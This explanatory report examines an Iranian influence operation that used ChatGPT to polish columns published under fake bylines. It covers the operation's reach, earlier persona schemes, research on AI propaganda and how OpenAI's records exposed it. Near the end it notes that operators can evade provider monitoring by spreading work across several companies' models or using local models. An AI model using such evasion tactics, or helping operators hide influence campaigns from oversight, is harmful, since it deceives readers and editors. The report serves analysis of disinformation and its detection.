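Republication is the best-documented sign that particular articles spread. According to i24NEWS, the Gonzalez article that attacked Iran International and alleged that Netanyahu had pushed Trump into the war appeared in two left-wing American sites, LA Progressive and CounterPunch. LA Progressive also ran one of the operation's articles on Jared Kushner's business ties in the Gulf. Modern Diplomacy published an article by Hoskins on France's decision to bar the Israeli minister Itamar Ben Gvir, so its request for an institutional affiliation evidently did not keep Hoskins out. These three sites bring the number of outlets known to have published the operation's work from nine to at least 12.

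Appearing on both LA Progressive and CounterPunch does not necessarily double an article's readership, because the two sites probably share some readers. It would also be useful to know whether an editor at one site saw the article on the other and asked to reprint it, which would be a sign of genuine interest, or whether the operators sent it to both, which would show only that they were persistent.

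The operators benefited more when an outlet promoted an article than when their own accounts did, because the outlet's posts reached people who had chosen to follow it. Mina confirms that several publications shared articles this way, but does not report how many likes or shares the posts received. NPR, Iran Journal, i24NEWS and Miller do not report these figures for individual articles either. Facebook normally displays them under a post, so reporters could have recorded them for any posts that were still online. Daily Kos posts usually show readers' comments and recommendations, and the Hoskins posts were still up on 8 October.

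A citation by a politician, a scholar or a well-known commentator would be better evidence of influence than a few hundred likes, but none of these four accounts mentions one. OpenAI's rating also suggests there was none, since amplification by someone prominent would have justified level 5.

The outlets could most directly show how many people read the articles. Websites usually record how often visitors open each page, and deleting an article does not normally delete those records. Middle East Monitor could publish the totals for its 21 articles, with the countries the visitors came from. It should separate visits before 8 October from those after, because NPR and others then gave people a new reason to look.

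None of these records would show whether the articles changed anyone's opinion of the war. Researchers could test that by showing some people an article and others an unrelated one, then comparing their views. The effect would probably depend on the outlet. Many CounterPunch readers already opposed American military action, so another article against it could do little to change their opinions. The Port St. Joe Star has a much smaller audience, but its mostly Republican readers may have been less familiar with the arguments in a mild column about the war's cost.

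### Did the exposure give the articles more attention?

More people have probably heard of Ervin Hoskins since 8 October than read articles under his name before then. AL-Monitor and The Straits Times both ran AFP's story about the operation, and other news organisations published their own. The same caution applies to these outlets, since NPR's total audience, for example, is not the number of people who read its story about OpenAI.

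The additional attention went mainly to the invented authors rather than their arguments. Most of the stories summarised the articles in a sentence or two and immediately told readers that the byline was false, which is very different from reading Hoskins's column believing he was a worried American. AL-Monitor's story was especially useful for warning readers, because its audience may also have read Middle East Monitor.

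There were some exceptions. NPR linked to Hoskins's Daily Kos page, and The Jerusalem Post gave the headlines of two articles. A few people must have read the operation's work for the first time as a result, though they knew the bylines were fake.

The greater risk is that the coverage made the operation seem more powerful than it was. The ABC's headline, as Cedar News reproduces it, describes the operation as using ChatGPT to "influence Australians", which many readers will take to mean it succeeded. International press coverage could even help the operators impress a future client, although getting caught counts against a covert service. Real American critics of the war may also be harmed if readers start to suspect that anyone who makes the same argument works for Iran.

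These are good reasons to report the reach accurately, but not to keep the operation secret. Without the disclosure, editors would have had no reason to remove the articles or stop accepting new ones.

The publicity could also lead someone to rate Bogus Bylines too high. If the Australian foreign minister did address the case in parliament, this would not be the kind of policy response that justifies level 6, because the government would have been responding to the exposure of Alice Johnson, not to anything she had persuaded it to believe.

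## Would the scheme have worked without AI?

The scheme would probably have worked without AI, though it would have taken more effort and perhaps a better writer of English. Operators placed articles by invented columnists in real publications years before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and one network did so slightly faster than Bogus Bylines.

### Invented writers before Bogus Bylines

The Jerusalem Post reports that OpenAI compared the seven personas with Alice Donovan. Donovan emailed CounterPunch on 26 February 2016, introducing herself as "a beginner freelance journalist". *Kremlin trolls burned across the Internet as Washington debated options* (2017), a Washington Post investigation that ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that the email arrived at 3:26 a.m., the middle of the day in Moscow. CounterPunch and at least ten other online publications ran her work. Her first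 articles weren't especially political, but later ones attacked Hillary Clinton during the 2016 election campaign and then Trump's conduct of the war in Syria. CounterPunch published her last piece for the site on 16 October 2017, almost 20 months after her first email.

In July 2018 American prosecutors charged 12 officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, with hacking offences related to the election. The indictment names Alice Donovan as a fictitious identity that the officers used on Facebook. After the Post contacted CounterPunch, its editors looked into the work published under Donovan's name and found material copied from other writers. Copying is an easy way to get fluent English without a chatbot, but anyone can detect it by pasting a sentence into a search engine.

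CounterPunch also published Sophia Gonzalez, an Iranian persona from a network that used ChatGPT. About ten years earlier, before chatbots, the site had published Donovan, a Russian persona, and its editors had since written publicly about that case.

The network around "Raphael Badani" is a closer match to the Iranian scheme. In July 2020 the Daily Beast, an American news site, reported that at least 19 invented writers had placed more than 90 opinion pieces in 46 publications over about a year. The pieces tended to praise the United Arab Emirates and attack Qatar, Turkey and Iran. Some ran in larger outlets than the Iranian operators are known to have reached, including the Washington Examiner and Newsmax. Badani supposedly advised clients on geopolitical risk, and his portrait was a stolen photograph of a Californian businessman. Some of the other writers had computer-generated faces,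 so the network used AI, but no public chatbot could yet write a publishable column.

In the Margaux Blanchard case, a chatbot probably wrote the articles themselves. Press Gazette, a British trade publication, reported in August 2025 that at least six outlets, including Wired and Business Insider, had removed her work. Jacob Furedi, the editor of a new magazine, had become suspicious of her pitch about a Colorado town called Gravemont, which doesn't exist. Nobody has shown that Blanchard had a political purpose.

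| Case | Personas | Articles | Outlets | Duration | Source of the text | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice Donovan | 1 | Unconfirmed | At least 11 | At least 20 months, counting from her first pitch | Partly copied from other writers | An FBI investigation that the Washington Post made public |
| Raphael Badani network | At least 19 | More than 90 | 46 | About a year | Unconfirmed, but before public chatbots | A Daily Beast investigation |
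| Margaux Blanchard | 1 | Unconfirmed | At least 6 | Unconfirmed | Probably a chatbot | An editor's doubts about a pitch |
| Bogus Bylines | 7 | Almost 100 | More than a dozen in Mina's account of OpenAI's findings, at least 20 in the Washington Post's | About 15 months | English drafts that ChatGPT revised | OpenAI's records of how the operators used ChatGPT |

The Badani network placed at least seven articles a month without a chatbot, and Bogus Bylines placed between six and seven, so an operation can reach this size without one. The comparison can't isolate the effect of AI, because the Badani network had more personas, may have had more staff, and approached mostly conservative outlets, which may have been more receptive.

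Blanchard's case suggests that leaving the writing to AI can even be a disadvantage. One search could show that Gravemont was invented, while the Lamington article on the Knesset was about a real crisis. The Iranian operators started from their own drafts, which may have helped them avoid this kind of mistake.

### What ChatGPT added

According to the Jerusalem Post, OpenAI believes that AI gives operators greater scale, efficiency, linguistic fluency and editorial ability. OpenAI was more modest about its two October cases. It said that AI made some of the work easier, and Bot Mutiny quotes it as saying that the cases "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". OpenAI has a commercial interest in how people judge its product, but the earlier cases support its more modest claim.

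Scale is the least convincing of the four benefits. Almost 100 articles in 15 months is about one and a half a week, which many newspaper columnists manage alone. Propagandists with enough staff could also produce content at scale before AI. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* gives the example of Russia's Internet Research Agency, where 400 people produced almost 1,000 items a week at the height of the 2016 election campaign. A chatbot could save much of that labour. In Bogus Bylines, this would have helped most with the social media comments, which hardly anyone responded to.

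ChatGPT probably saved the operators a modest amount of time. If a human editor had needed two hours to polish each article, which is a guess, 100 articles would have taken 200 hours, or five working weeks spread over more than a year. An organisation with paid staff could have managed even twice that. Using ChatGPT also meant the operators didn't have to tell an English-speaking editor about the scheme.

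The best argument that AI mattered is that it helped the operators write fluent English. Darren Linvill, the Clemson researcher, told NPR that AI was valuable to the Iranian operators "above and beyond just being a shortcut". He thinks an operation like theirs would have struggled much more a few years ago to write English that real outlets would publish.

Invented Americans had already got letters and guest columns into American newspapers by 2019, when the security company FireEye described their network and judged with low confidence that it served Iranian interests. Facebook removed related accounts that it traced to Iran. The case weakens Linvill's argument but doesn't refute it, because a letter to the editor is much shorter than a column and easier to get right.

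ChatGPT can write well enough for some newspapers. Fox News describes an earlier case in which a China-linked user had it generate long Spanish articles hostile to the United States. Mainstream Latin American outlets published them, some with bylines crediting a Chinese company. If the company paid for the space, editors may not have chosen those articles on merit.

How much ChatGPT improved the writing in Bogus Bylines depends on the English drafts that the operators pasted in. ChatGPT may have made the difference between acceptance and rejection if the drafts were barely readable, but it only copyedited them if they were nearly publishable. OpenAI presumably has both the drafts and the edited versions of many articles, and could largely settle the question by publishing a few pairs. Even a good draft wouldn't prove that the operators could have managed without AI, because they may have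 used another AI program to write it.

The Badani network satisfied editors at 46 publications without a chatbot to check its drafts against their guidelines, perhaps because its writers knew the American opinion press or had read the guidelines themselves.

Placement in real outlets seems to have mattered more than any of the four. OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) describes an Iranian network that used ChatGPT to generate whole articles for five websites. The network relied more heavily on AI than Bogus Bylines did but attracted little engagement. Donovan and the Badani network had no chatbot, but they had access to established readerships.

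### Studies of AI and propaganda

The best measurement of what happens when a real propaganda operation adopts AI comes from DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian influence operation. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025), which Linvill co-wrote, compared the site before and after it began using OpenAI's GPT-3 on 20 September 2023.

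The study collected nearly every post from before the site's exposure and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Until September, the site copied stories almost word for word from a few other outlets. It then began rewording them but kept the facts and quotations. The date of the change is fairly secure because some articles contained leftover notes from the model, including one stating that GPT-3 had generated the text.

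Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. This figure is cautious because the site had slowed down in the two months before the change, and the researchers used the busier period before that as their baseline. The range of subjects also seems to have widened. A score for the mix of topics rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which the researchers call almost double, though the increase is about 55%. The score averages the mix within each article, so it is only indirect evidence that the site as a whole covered more subjects.

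Wack and colleagues then tested whether quality had suffered. They showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the change and ten published after. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with an article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible either way.

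The paper acknowledges that the study can't show AI caused the whole increase in output, because the operators may have hired staff or changed their methods at the same time. The 2.4 figure also doesn't apply to Bogus Bylines. DC Weekly could publish everything it produced, but the Iranian operators needed an editor to accept most of their articles, and writing twice as many drafts would not have doubled the space available at Middle East Monitor.

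The result on quality is more relevant. DC Weekly's older articles were copies of professional work, much of it by native English speakers, and the AI versions were about as persuasive. A team in Iran writing in a second language might therefore gain more from AI than DC Weekly did. AI can also solve Donovan's problem by rewording a stolen article so thoroughly that a search for its sentences finds nothing.

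An earlier experiment used propaganda closer to the Iranian case. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, compared articles by foreign propagandists with versions that GPT-3 had written on the same themes. According to Stanford HAI, a university research institute, the sample was 8,221 Americans, and the six original articles came from covert campaigns originating in Russia or Iran. About 24% of respondents who read nothing agreed with an article's main claim, compared with about 47% of those who read the original propaganda and about 44% of those who read the GPT-3 version.

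Propagandists could therefore already write persuasive English without a language model. Goldstein and colleagues also found that GPT-3's text became more persuasive when a fluent English speaker edited the instructions or chose among the results. In Bogus Bylines, people supplied the draft and the model improved it, so Goldstein's experiment doesn't measure what the operators did. Both studies used GPT-3, which is far weaker than the models available in 2026, so their estimates of AI's quality are probably too low.

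Neither study showed articles to editors, whose decisions determined whether Bogus Bylines worked. A researcher could send editors matched pitches with and without AI polishing, but that would deceive them in much the same way as the operators did. A fairer but less realistic test could use editors who agreed in advance to judge a batch of anonymous pitches.

*Generative Propaganda*, a 2025 interview study with almost the same title as the DC Weekly paper, questions how much deception explains propagandists' use of AI. It covered people who make or counter political content in Taiwan and India, and found that Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious, partly to reduce legal risks. They wanted to persuade people and had less need to fool them. Bogus Bylines needed to persuade and to fool people, but its essential deception, the false byline, required no AI.

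### How using ChatGPT exposed the operation

The operators' use of ChatGPT also let OpenAI see preparations that no editor or reporter could. Mina points out that OpenAI and Anthropic could see instructions, datasets and production processes in their investigations, while journalists usually have only the published material.

Linvill told NPR that the Russian operators in OpenAI's other October case had used AI as a shortcut for their reports, and "it helped get them caught". The same is true of the Iranian operators. Small slips can also expose much larger organisations. OpenAI's *Operation “Sneer Review”* (2025) describes Chinese-language users who drafted internal performance reviews as well as posts. In another Chinese case, CyberScoop reports, OpenAI had evidence of only one ChatGPT account, but the material described hundreds of staff and thousands of fake social media accounts. OpenAI's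 August 2026 investigation of a Russian campaign began with AI-generated posts and led to a website full of copied academic work.

OpenAI had a detailed view of the operation but did not expose it especially quickly. Bogus Bylines had been publishing for about 15 months when OpenAI disclosed it, while the Daily Beast exposed the Badani network after about a year without access to anyone's chatbot records. OpenAI may have needed much of those 15 months to notice the accounts and trace the articles, and it isn't known when the operators first used ChatGPT.

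Sharing evidence about a fake writer matters as much as having it. The FBI had identified Donovan as a probable Russian troll more than a year before the Post's story, but it followed its usual practice and told no one, and she went on pitching articles. Luke Rudkowski, a founder of We Are Change, one of the sites that published her, told the Post that he wished the FBI had been more open, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. OpenAI contacted at least PeaceVoice and then published all seven names, which let other editors search their archives.

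Reporters and ordinary recipients can also catch operations that use AI more heavily. Tom's Hardware describes The Wire by Acutus, a site that published 94 articles automatically and used bots to interview real people under invented reporters' names. One recipient became suspicious of an email full of loaded questions, and the head of an AI safety group ran it through a detection tool. A scan of the archive then classified 69% of the articles as entirely machine-generated. The Iranian operators' emails were more ordinary, and no recipient is known to have raised an alarm.

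An operator can avoid OpenAI's scrutiny fairly easily. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that malicious users increasingly seemed to combine several companies' models, which would leave each company with only part of the evidence. The Chinese operation with one known ChatGPT account also used local models. If the Iranian team had polished the Hoskins columns with a model on its own computers, OpenAI would have had no prompts to examine.

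The way influence operations are detected also affects how much AI appears to matter in the known cases. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, according to Bot Mutiny. It finds them largely because they use its products, so its record leaves out teams that hire a good English writer and never open ChatGPT. Some of those teams may be placing columns now, and an editor would have no more reason to suspect them than CounterPunch had to suspect Donovan.
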